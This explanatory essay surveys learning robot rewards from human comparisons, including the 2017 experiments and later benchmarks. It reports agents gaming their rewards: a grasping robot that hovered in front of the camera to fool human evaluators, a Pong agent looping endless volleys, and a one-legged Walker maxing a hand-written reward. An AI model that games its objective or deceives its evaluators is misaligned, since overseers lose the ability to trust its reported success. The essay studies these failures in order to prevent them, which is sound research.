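# Can a reward learned from a few hundred human comparisons be trusted to train robot control policies?

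## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what it means to trust it

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot when nobody can write a formula for doing the task well. People watch pairs of short clips of the robot moving and pick the better one. A neural network learns from these choices to score the robot's behaviour at every moment, and the robot's controller then learns to maximise its total score. Two research groups independently proposed the idea in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up to simulated robots with many joints, and variants of the method later helped turn language models into chat assistants.

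The score is learned from very little data. A typical robotics experiment uses between a few hundred and about two thousand human choices, and the controller may then train on the resulting score for dozens of simulated hours. It is far from obvious that the score still reflects what people wanted after that much training.

### Policies, returns and simulated bodies

In continuous control, an action is a list of real numbers, such as the torque at each joint or the velocity of a gripper, and the controller must produce a new one many times a second. Much of the evidence comes from bodies simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner whose action consists of six torques, each between −1 and 1. It is rewarded for moving forward and penalized for moving backward, according to its Gymnasium documentation page, *Half Cheetah*. The Humanoid, also in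 the Gymnasium library, takes 17 torques and has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Simulated arms that open drawers or slide plates are the other common test bed.

A policy is a rule that maps the robot's current state (joint angles, speeds, positions of nearby objects) to an action. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The robot receives a numerical reward at every step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

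A programmer can write the reward for HalfCheetah in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to compute the reward from the robot's sensors. Benchmarks still favour tasks like HalfCheetah, because an experimenter can hide the true reward from the learner and use it afterwards to measure what the policy achieved. The true return is the total of the true reward over an episode, and the predicted return is the total of the learned reward. When the two diverge, the learned reward is no longer a reliable measure of what the policy achieves.

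### From choices to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues run three processes at the same time. A policy acts in the simulator and trains on the current reward model, the network that outputs a reward for each state and action. A program takes pairs of segments from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person. A supervised learner keeps refitting the reward model to the person's answers so far. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still uses this loop to train a simulated robot arm, updating the reward model and the policy in turn, but a vision-language model does the judging instead of a person.

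A segment lasts one or two seconds. In the 2017 robot tasks it was 1.5 seconds, or between 15 and 60 time steps. The person answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards every "can't tell". An answer took three to five seconds on average, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour of someone's time. Needing only a few hundred comparisons matters because one person can then define a new task in about an hour, as with the backflip that OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports training from around 900 answers.

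To turn choices into numbers, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Add up the reward model's outputs over segment A and call the total R(A), then do the same for segment B. The probability that a person prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

which depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap in points between two players predicting who will win. Suppose the two sums are 3 and 2. Then exp 3 is about 20.1, exp 2 is about 7.4, and the predicted probability is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73.

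Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable. Write y = 1 if the person prefers A, y = 0 if the person prefers B, and y = 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss on one comparison is

loss = −y · log P(A ≻ B) − (1 − y) · log P(B ≻ A).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The push on the two sums is proportional to the gap between label and prediction, so it is weaker after the expected answer, A (0.27), than after the surprising one, B (0.73). *PrefMoE* (2026), a recent proposal for a more elaborate reward model, uses the same formula and loss. Christiano and colleagues made one correction, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This barely changes the predicted probability of A, from 0.73 to 0.71, but it keeps a single accidental answer on an obvious pair from distorting the fit.

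The label applies to a whole segment, while the policy needs a reward at every step. A total reward of 3 over 30 steps could be 0.1 at each step, or 3 at the step when the foot lands and 0 at the others. Only other comparisons, in which the same movements appear alongside different ones, can distinguish these cases. If the reward were a weighted sum of hand-picked features, the fit would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two segments' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A neural network is far less constrained. The 2017 reward model for robots was small, with two layers of 64 units, but it had 4,096 weights between those layers alone and was fit to 700 answers, most of them just "left" or "right". Many different settings of the weights fit the answers about equally well, and they may give very different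 rewards to a posture that no clip contains.

### What the comparisons leave open

No number of comparisons between equal-length segments can determine the reward's offset. If both segments have k steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises both sums by kc. The difference between the sums stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. For example, 3 + kc against 2 + kc still gives 0.73. Christiano and colleagues call the reward's position "underdetermined" and rescale the outputs to have mean zero and a constant spread.

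Adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length. If all episodes have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's undiscounted return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Suppose instead that an episode stops when the robot falls, and that a reward of +0.5 per step is shifted down by 1 to −0.5. A robot that stays up for 1,000 steps then collects −500, while one that falls at step 20 collects −10, so the best policy is to fall immediately. Christiano and colleagues gave their robots fixed-length episodes and replaced the early stop with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They said they did this because stopping at a fall would reveal information about the task, but the change also makes the offset harmless.

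The scale of the reward also affects the fit. Doubling all rewards turns returns of 3 and 2 into 6 and 4 and raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The fitted scale reflects how consistently people answer. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the difference in returns by a "rationality coefficient" β, which is high for a reliable labeller and low for an erratic one. The comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward's scale. A somewhat noisy labeller can be more informative than a perfect one, because how often people get a pair "wrong" indicates how close the two segments are, whereas perfect answers give only their order.

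Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out the ideal case in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the noise in people's answers followed the formula exactly, and they compared every pair of fragments of every length infinitely often, their answers would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparisons between fragments of unequal length, including an empty one, determine the offset. Real projects compare fragments of equal length, collect only a few hundred answers, and rely on people whose errors follow no formula.

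An ensemble, which is several reward models fitted to resampled versions of the same comparisons, can show how much the data leave uncertain. Christiano and colleagues used three models, each trained on a random draw with replacement, and averaged their normalised outputs. If the models agree on a pair, the labels presumably already determine the answer, so a new comparison should be more useful where they disagree. The program therefore sent people the pairs with the most disagreement, though Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models learn from the same labels and have the same architecture, so they can make the same errors. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) compared disagreement among five reward models with their actual error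 and found that the disagreement understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8.

### Why optimising is harder than predicting

The usual check on a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training that it orders correctly. Those comparisons come from the same distribution as the training data, but the states the policy visits do not. The policy's actions determine which states come next, and training steers it towards states with high predicted reward. A state can have high predicted reward either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the reward model is fitted to compare trajectories correctly but used to train an agent.

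A toy calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose fifty familiar gaits each have a true return of 10, which the reward model estimates with independent errors of standard deviation 1. Another fifty strange gaits, which no person has seen, each have a true return of 8, and the model's errors on them have standard deviation 3. If one gait of each sort is drawn at random, the familiar one has the higher predicted return about three times in four. If the search covers all hundred, the highest predicted return is around 12.2 among the familiar gaits and 14.7 among the strange ones, so the search nearly always picks a strange gait with a true return of 8. The two cases use the same reward model and differ only in optimisation strength, which is how hard the search pushes towards high predicted reward. Exploitation is behaviour that raises predicted return through the model's errors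 while true return falls or stays the same. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same pattern, which it calls overoptimisation.

As the policy improves, it reaches states that differ from those in the labelled data, which is a distribution shift. *REBEL* (2023), a paper on robot control, attributes part of the problem to the fitting step, which ignores how the clips depend on the policy. Collecting comparisons online, while the policy trains, helps a good deal because when the policy drifts into a state that the reward model overrates, a person soon sees clips of that state and marks it down. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising it sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. Online comparisons are less effective at correcting states that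 the reward model underrates, because the policy avoids those states and people see few clips of them.

Liu and colleagues describe another safeguard in language-model training, the standard penalty for straying from a reference policy. Without it, the policy may drift too far and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. A robot that starts with random movements has no competent reference policy to stay near.

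### What "it generalises" can mean

Someone who reports that a learned reward generalises may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest sense of trusting a learned reward is that the policy trained alongside it ends up behaving well. Both networks change throughout training, and the newest comparisons cover the policy's latest behaviour, so the reward model only has to be right about the next improvement. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels to give enough weight to recent behaviour. A good final policy is evidence that the whole sequence of reward models guided training well, but the last one may no longer give low reward to mistakes that the policy stopped making long ago.

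Reusing a reward requires a stronger claim, that someone could freeze the reward model, discard the policy, train a new one from scratch and get a high true return. In this retraining test, the new policy goes through its own early phase of poor behaviour and may settle on a different way of moving, while nobody corrects the reward model's scores. Anyone who wants to treat the learned reward as a description of the task, or give it to a colleague who uses a different algorithm, relies on this claim.

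A further claim is that the reward holds up under a stronger optimiser or in a changed world. Some robots use a planner, which simulates many candidate action sequences at each step and favours those with the highest predicted return, and an engineer can change a setting to make it search harder. One reward model that Bakshi and Bose trained on 500 comparisons of a drawer-opening arm had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores across the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of 0.07 with true return, which is barely better than guessing. Skalse and colleagues observe that no guarantee is possible if a new environment makes very different states reachable. The reward in those states depends mostly on how the network happens to extrapolate. In both cases, whether the reward holds up depends on coverage, which is how well the labelled segments span the states and actions that the optimiser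 will reach.

### Mistakes by the model and mistakes by people

A policy can also go wrong when the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the people watching, so a reward model that accurately predicted their choices would reward the trick. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the behavior. The team drew thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

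A simple way to tell the cases apart is to show a clip of the suspect behaviour to a careful person with a good view. If that person dislikes a clip that the reward model scores highly, and the original labellers would have disliked it too, the reward model is at fault and a few new labels may fix it. If the careful person dislikes the clip but the original labellers like it, the fault lies with the labellers or with what they could see. An original labeller is a poor judge here because, as Bakshi and Bose point out, a check against that labeller cannot detect a bias that the labeller and the reward model share.

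People also make random errors, which are less worrying than systematic ones because they tend to cancel as labels accumulate. In a crowd-sourced data set that Bakshi and Bose used, people's labels matched the true ranking on 73% of HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of pairs for Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot. The formula lets systematic errors into the learned reward because it sums rewards as if every moment of a clip counted equally, while Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that beginnings and endings weigh disproportionately on human judgement. The standard walking tasks also penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues dropped that penalty because people can't see torques in a video.

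Many experiments avoid these problems by using synthetic labels, where a program compares the two segments' true rewards and answers in the person's place. Human error can't explain why a policy fails with noise-free synthetic labels, but a successful policy doesn't show whether people would have answered as well as the program.

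## The 2017 experiments: simulated robots trained from 700 comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated robot tasks on rewards learned from 700 human comparisons per task. The true reward was hidden during this training, yet the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on it. Riad Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014, but their continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom and their rewards were linear in hand-coded features. Some of the 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the reward model had to learn which features mattered.

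### One pass through the loop

A run starts with random network weights, so the robot twitches and falls over. A quarter of all comparisons, or 175 out of 700, come from this behaviour. The program then asks for labels at a rate that falls as training goes on, in proportion to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000),

where T is the number of simulation steps so far. The rate has halved by two million steps and is down to a quarter by six million. In a run of six million steps, half of the remaining 525 comparisons would arrive in the first two million steps and about a fifth in the last two million. The schedule is a compromise. The reward model has to be decent from the start, but it also needs fresh labels when the policy reaches new states. With human labellers the program could follow the schedule only roughly, because people worked at uneven rates.

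The program draws ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair it shows a person, and keeps the pairs on which the three reward models disagree most. According to the conference version of Christiano and colleagues' paper, the candidates come from the policy's latest behaviour. Suppose the models give clip A a 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 probability of being preferred in a pair of running clips, and 0.5 each in a pair of falling clips. The program shows the person the running clips, because the models disagree about those and give identical predictions for the falling clips.

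The program then refits the three models. For each model, it holds out a fraction 1/e of the labels, about 37%, for validation, so with 700 comparisons each model learns from roughly 440. A penalty on large weights limits memorisation, and the program adjusts its strength to keep the loss on the held-out labels 10% to 50% above the loss on the training labels. The loss also includes the allowance for 10% random answers.

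The policy trains on the averaged reward with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely but limits how much each update can change the policy. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that tolerates a changing reward, and TRPO learns only from fresh behaviour, so it never uses scores from an outdated reward model. PEBBLE, a 2021 successor, instead keeps old experience and rescores it. With TRPO, however, the policy may stop exploring before the reward has settled, so Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions. This was the only TRPO setting they adjusted.

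### Eight tasks and the people who judged them

The eight tasks were Hopper, Walker (a two-legged robot), Swimmer, HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, Reacher (an arm that brings its tip to a target), and a single and a double pendulum balanced on a cart. Their true rewards are simple polynomials of distances, positions and velocities. Most are linear, and none is above second degree. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have sufficed for these tasks, but say they chose a neural network so that the same system could also learn more complex ones.

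The simplicity of the true rewards probably also helped the reward network extrapolate. The network is piecewise linear, so its output continues in a straight line far from its training data. If it has learned from slow clips that moving right faster is better, it will tend to apply the same rule to speeds that no clip contains. That is correct on HalfCheetah, but there is no reason to expect this kind of extrapolation to be correct for a task like folding cloth.

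Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm labelled six of the tasks. An author labelled Reacher and HalfCheetah because time was short. The contractors' instructions were short but specific. On Hopper, the centre of the robot should move to the right, and if two clips are about equal on that, the one with the higher centre is better. On Reacher, being near the target for a while and far from it for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. The contractors were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. In addition to the 700 answers, then, the training relied on someone who understood the task to put its goal into words and decide how to settle close cases.

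For comparison, Christiano and colleagues ran the same system with 350, 700 and 1,400 noise-free synthetic labels, and also trained policies directly on the true reward. Each of these results is an average over five runs, while the human result on each task comes from a single run.

### How well the policies did

With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. Average performance was comparable, but training was less stable and results varied more from run to run. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task.

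These efficiency figures are rough. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot with the random seed alone, so one run isn't enough to separate the effect of the labels from luck. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. There is better evidence that a reward learned from 700 comparisons can train a good policy, because the runs with human labels succeeded on a range of robot bodies and the synthetic results are averages.

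On Ant, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. The instructions told contractors to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, then at how high its centre was, and to use speed only to break ties. The task's own reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. The contractors were thus teaching a somewhat different reward from the true one. The resulting policy earned more true reward, and much of that gain came from the instructions. A learned reward can evidently differ from the true reward and still be better to train on, if it guides the robot through the early stages of training.

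More strangely, 1,400 synthetic labels gave slightly better policies than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is better shaped, meaning that it also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. A label covers a whole segment, so some credit for a leap may go to the crouch before it. One of the paper's conference reviewers found this explanation unsatisfying, because synthetic comparisons contain only part of the information in the true reward and so should do strictly worse.

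The published version adds that the scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus may explain the advantage. This is plausible because the program rescales the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1, and an entropy bonus of 0.01 affects training differently when the reward is that size than when it is ten times smaller. If this explanation is right, the advantage has little to do with the quality of the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues ran no experiment to decide between the explanations.

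### Backflips and a one-legged cheetah

The method is meant for tasks with no known reward, and Christiano and colleagues tried it on such tasks with the same settings they used for the benchmarks. They taught Hopper to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The robot flips, lands upright and repeats. They also taught HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. OpenAI says the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. At 1.5 seconds per clip, the 900 pairs contain 45 minutes of footage, so a person saw about 1% of what the robot did.

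OpenAI also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, for comparison. It comes to

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide),

where joint effort adds up each joint's action times its speed. This also produces a backflip, but a "less elegant" one in OpenAI's judgement. No true reward exists for a backflip, so the evidence for both versions is video. The authors gave all the feedback for the new behaviours themselves, so these results also say little about how well an outsider would do.

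The researchers disagreed about whether the number of labels was still a problem. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post about the same project, wrote that the number of pairs people had to compare, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall for real-world use.

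### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. After each removal, they retrained on the robot tasks with 700 synthetic labels and averaged the results of five runs.

Replacing segments with single time steps made the results much worse, and matching the original results that way would have taken significantly more comparisons. People also need some context to judge a clip. When clips were very short, labellers spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

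In another variant, the reward model learned from the exact total reward of each segment instead of from comparisons. Each label carried far more information, but this variant did much worse on the robot tasks. This is probably because true rewards vary widely in size, which makes them harder to predict than which of two segments is better.

On some robot tasks, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement had done worse than choosing them at random. Several of the same researchers revisited the method a year later in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They found that it gave no improvement over random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped it.

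Disagreement nevertheless remains the most common way to choose pairs by uncertainty, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). *PB²* (2025) reports that ensembles quickly lose diversity, which may leave their models too similar to disagree usefully. *LEMUR* (2026) tested a related method on simulated robots, picking the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates, and found only a modest gain over random choice. It found a larger effect from changing how much behaviour each question covered.

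### Gathering every comparison at the start

The most important ablation changed only the timing of the comparisons. A program still labeled 700 comparisons just as accurately, but it labeled them all at the beginning of training. The simulated robots performed poorly because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

On HalfCheetah, an untrained policy produces clips of a robot twitching in place. Comparisons between these clips can show that drifting right is better than drifting left, but they contain no information about galloping or sliding along upside down, because the robot hasn't done either yet. Once the policy has learned to move, the reward model has to extrapolate on nearly every state the policy visits, and no new labels are collected to correct it.

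The clearest example comes from the Atari game Pong, where offline training sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. The result was extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. Leike and colleagues show the same behaviour and explain it slightly differently. When human feedback stops early, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that nobody has labelled, and its estimates may be too high. In their example, the agent learned to keep hitting the ball back and forth rather than win or lose a point.

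The two accounts describe different errors, a missing reward for scoring and an inflated reward for rallying, but either error would produce the endless volley. The offline Atari runs used 5,000 labels, about seven times as many as a robot task, but the larger number did not help when all the comparisons came from the wrong part of the game.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be interleaved with reinforcement learning rather than provided once. That is a fair reading of their results, but their offline labels came from the start of training, when behaviour is least informative. They did not try a fixed set of comparisons that included competent behaviour, which would have much better coverage. Researchers still use fixed sets of feedback, partly for convenience. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trains reward models on fixed sets of ratings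 for Reacher, the double pendulum and HalfCheetah, because this removes choices such as how often to ask for feedback and makes learning methods easier to compare.

### Hints in the simulator

A learned reward can look better than it is if the simulator's rule for ending an episode reveals the task. In the standard version of Hopper, the episode ends when the robot falls. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and outputs +1 at every step. The robot collects more reward the longer it stays up, so the policy learns to balance, and an experimenter who looks only at the policy might credit the reward model.

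The documentation of imitation, an open-source library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, calls the use of such tasks for evaluation "deeply misleading". Its examples are CartPole, where the episode ends when a pole falls over, and MountainCar, where it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. In both tasks, a reward model only has to learn the sign of the reward. Any positive constant reward trains a policy to keep the pole up, and any negative constant reward trains one to reach the hilltop quickly. The documentation also cites a 2021 result by Kostrikov and colleagues, in which an imitation learning algorithm reached a third of expert performance without any expert demonstrations.

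Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length episodes, which close this leak and make their results more convincing than results on the unmodified tasks would have been. The imitation library now raises an error by default when their method is trained on episodes of varying length, although users can turn the check off.

Dropping the torque penalty made the problem easier, because the method would otherwise have been scored on something labellers couldn't see in the videos and so couldn't teach. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can recover a reward that depends only on what is visible on video. On a physical robot, large torques use energy and wear out gearboxes. An engineer who wants to limit them would still have to write a penalty by hand or show labellers more than a video.

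### A grasp that fooled the camera

The robot hand that hovered in front of an object and only appeared to grasp it failed differently from the Pong agent. The Pong agent exploited errors in the reward model, and a person who watched its volleys could have rated them poorly. In the grasping task, people watched the hand and approved, so the policy was exploiting the human evaluators' errors. Online comparisons could have stopped the volleys, but they don't protect against behavior that fools the people making the comparisons.

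*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article on agents that meet an objective as literally stated but miss its intent, likewise attributes the false grasp to inaccurate human feedback and lists poor generalisation by the reward model as a separate cause. Accordingly, the white lines that OpenAI added to the scene changed what people could see but not the learning algorithm. OpenAI reported the case as a short animation without success rates, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

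Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose changing how the answers are interpreted instead. They describe behaviour by a list of features, each present to some degree, and assume that a person's rating is the sum of each feature's value times the degree to which the person believes it is present. Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and nothing else matters. A person who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp gives it a rating of 1, and an ordinary reward model would learn that hovering is worth 1. With information about what the person believed, the learner can credit the rating to grasping and leave hovering at 0.

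Lang and Forré prove that the true values can be recovered in this way if people's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to separate the features. They offer theory and toy examples. Finding out what the person believed is hard in practice, and they suggest using large pretrained models to do it. For a robot with a known blind spot, adding a second camera is much simpler.

### What nobody tested in 2017

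Another reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. The published paper contains no measurement that would answer this. It reports the policies' true return, which is evidence about the reward model only for the period when the policy and the labels were changing together.

Nobody in the 2017 experiments froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy on it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work, including that of Christiano and colleagues, focused on the policy trained alongside the reward. The paper then runs this retraining test on HalfCheetah. There was some reason to expect a new policy to learn well in 2017, since a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained robot and so covered the clumsy behaviour that any new policy starts with. But the new policy might also have found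 a different way of moving that none of the 700 comparisons covered.

The experiments also tested each policy only on the simulated body and ground it had trained on. Nobody pushed a robot, changed the floor's friction or added weight to a leg to see whether the policy would recover or whether the reward model would still score the recovery sensibly.

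## Later benchmarks: fewer comparisons, simulated teachers and offline data

After 2017, much of the research on learning from comparisons aimed to get the same results with fewer comparisons. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) did this on simulated walking tasks with two changes: the robot explores before anyone labels anything, and the policy learns from all of its past experience.

### Exploring first and rescoring the past

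The 2017 system spent a quarter of its comparisons on a robot that could only twitch. PEBBLE's robot spends its first 10,000 steps exploring without any labels. It earns an artificial reward for novelty,

novelty = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour),

where the neighbours are the states it has already visited. A posture close to many earlier ones earns little and an unfamiliar one earns a lot, so the robot learns to move in varied ways. By the time people start labelling, the clips differ enough for a comparison to be informative.

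On Walker and Cheetah, with a budget of 1,400 comparisons, the program then collects labels in batches of 140 every 20,000 steps. For each batch, it picks pairs for which the reward model's prediction is close to 50:50, refits the reward model and resumes training the policy.

The policy trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, so it can reuse old experience. The program stores every step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and SAC draws on the whole store. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. If an early model gave a dragging gait 0.8 per step and new comparisons lowered that to 0.2, SAC would keep learning from the 0.8. PEBBLE therefore recalculates every stored reward after each refit. On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, this improved performance significantly, and the early exploration improved it further. Rescoring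 also requires more of the reward model than the 2017 loop did, because the latest version has to score both the robot's early flailing and its current gait.

In the main tests, a program answered the comparisons using the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE's policies for Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also reimplemented the 2017 method with a newer algorithm. Given at least as many comparisons, this version did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks with a simulated arm, but used far more comparisons, from 2,500 to 10,000 for simpler tasks such as closing a drawer and from 25,000 to 50,000 for opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole. At the three to five seconds per answer that people took in 2017, 50,000 comparisons would take 40 to 70 hours.

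The authors also taught some new behaviours themselves, each in at most an hour. A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 comparisons, Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200, and Hopper learned a backflip from 50, whereas the 2017 backflip took 900. The evidence for these behaviours is video, as it was for the 2017 backflip.

The claim that PEBBLE can avoid reward exploitation rests on one more demonstration. A Walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on only one leg. A Walker trained with PEBBLE on 200 human comparisons used both. This result is useful, but the flaw was in the hand-written reward, and the experiment did not test whether a policy could exploit errors in the learned one.

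### Simulated teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark from the same research group, tested how much such results depend on perfect answers. They wrote programs that read the true reward and then answer imperfectly, each with a different flaw:

- The noisy teacher chooses with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- The mistaken teacher flips 10% of its answers at random, including answers about obvious pairs.
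- The short-sighted teacher multiplies the reward at each step by 0.9 for every step that comes after it. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps then carry about 65% of the weight.
- The skipping teacher discards a pair if neither segment earns enough reward.
- A fifth teacher declares a tie when the totals are close.

PEBBLE and the reimplemented 2017 method did fairly well with perfect answers, ties and skipped pairs, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. On Quadruped, ties and skips were more useful than perfect labels, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly equal segments makes the model learn a difference that hardly matters. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that softens each label, did not help with wrong answers.

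Even the flawed teachers are probably easier to learn from than people. The mistaken teacher's 10% error rate is well below that of the crowd-sourced labels that Bakshi and Bose used. All the teachers get the reward directly from the simulator, while people have to judge from video. Most of the teachers add up reward over a segment exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, so the reward model already has the right form. The noisy and mistaken teachers make independent errors, whereas people who misread a scene are likely to misread similar scenes in the same way. The benchmark also tests only one flaw at a time.

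Lee and colleagues also plotted a learned reward and the true one over time on Walker and the sweeping task, and the two were reasonably well aligned. However, a perfect teacher had supplied the labels, and the plotted behaviour came from the policy trained on that reward, so the plots cover states where the reward model had good data. They list robustness to different dynamics or starting states among the topics that B-Pref does not explore in depth.

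### Do people judge reward or regret?

People may not compare segments by adding up reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every step earns a reward of −1. Suppose a robot is ten steps from its goal. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. Both segments earn −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose at random, although most people would surely prefer the first.

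The alternative is that people judge regret, or how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part in what happens,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the segment + V(end)),

where V is the highest return obtainable from a state. At ten steps from the goal, V is −10. Two steps towards the goal bring it to −8, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. Two steps away bring it to −12, and the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. With regret in place of summed reward, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a person picks the steps towards the goal.

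*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which proposed this model, found that it described people's choices better than summed reward did and produced better learned rewards. The paper left tests with deep learning to future work. The regret model assumes that people have some idea of the best possible behaviour. That is plausible when the task is walking to a goal, but less so when a newcomer watches a simulated robot's legs for one second.

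If people do judge segments by regret, the usual training procedure learns the optimal advantage instead of a reward, because it fits a function whose sum over a segment predicts people's choices. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action, by the amount of return lost by taking that action.

Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The highest possible total is zero, and a policy reaches it only by always choosing a best action. This reward is also easy to learn from, because it penalises each mistake immediately. They suggest that this is why the standard method works so well with human labels, even though summed reward describes human judgement poorly. Their explanation can't account for the 2017 result in which policies trained on 1,400 synthetic labels slightly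 outperformed those trained on the true reward, because the program that supplied those labels compared summed reward.

An approximate advantage is riskier. Comparisons don't determine its offset, so the best action in some states may score slightly above zero. If the robot can loop through such states, it gains reward on every lap and may never finish the task.

An optimal advantage is also specific to one body and one environment. Heavier legs or a slippery floor can change which action is best in a given posture, even if the task stays the same. A reward for moving forward would still apply after such a change, but the old advantage would still be highest for the actions that were best before it.

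### Ten comparisons and a fixed set of recordings

Since PEBBLE, researchers have built online methods that generate extra labels automatically, filter out noisy answers or explore where the reward model is uncertain. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the person with a language model and trained simulated four-legged robots on its rankings. But *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that online training keeps users involved and may expose them or the hardware to unsafe behaviour while the robot explores.

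Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training the policy on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. People compare segments of the recordings, a reward model trained on those comparisons scores every recorded step, and an algorithm learns a policy from the scored recordings without further trial and error.

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used only ten comparisons per simulated task. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each segment into a list of numbers, with similar movements getting similar numbers. The program then uses a calculation called optimal transport to match unlabelled segments to labelled ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. If one unlabelled segment mostly matches segments that won their comparisons and another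 mostly matches segments that lost, the program labels the first as better. It can produce thousands of labels from the ten comparisons. These labels agreed with the true ranking on 90% to 99% of pairs in six of the seven data sets checked, but on only 67% in the sweeping task.

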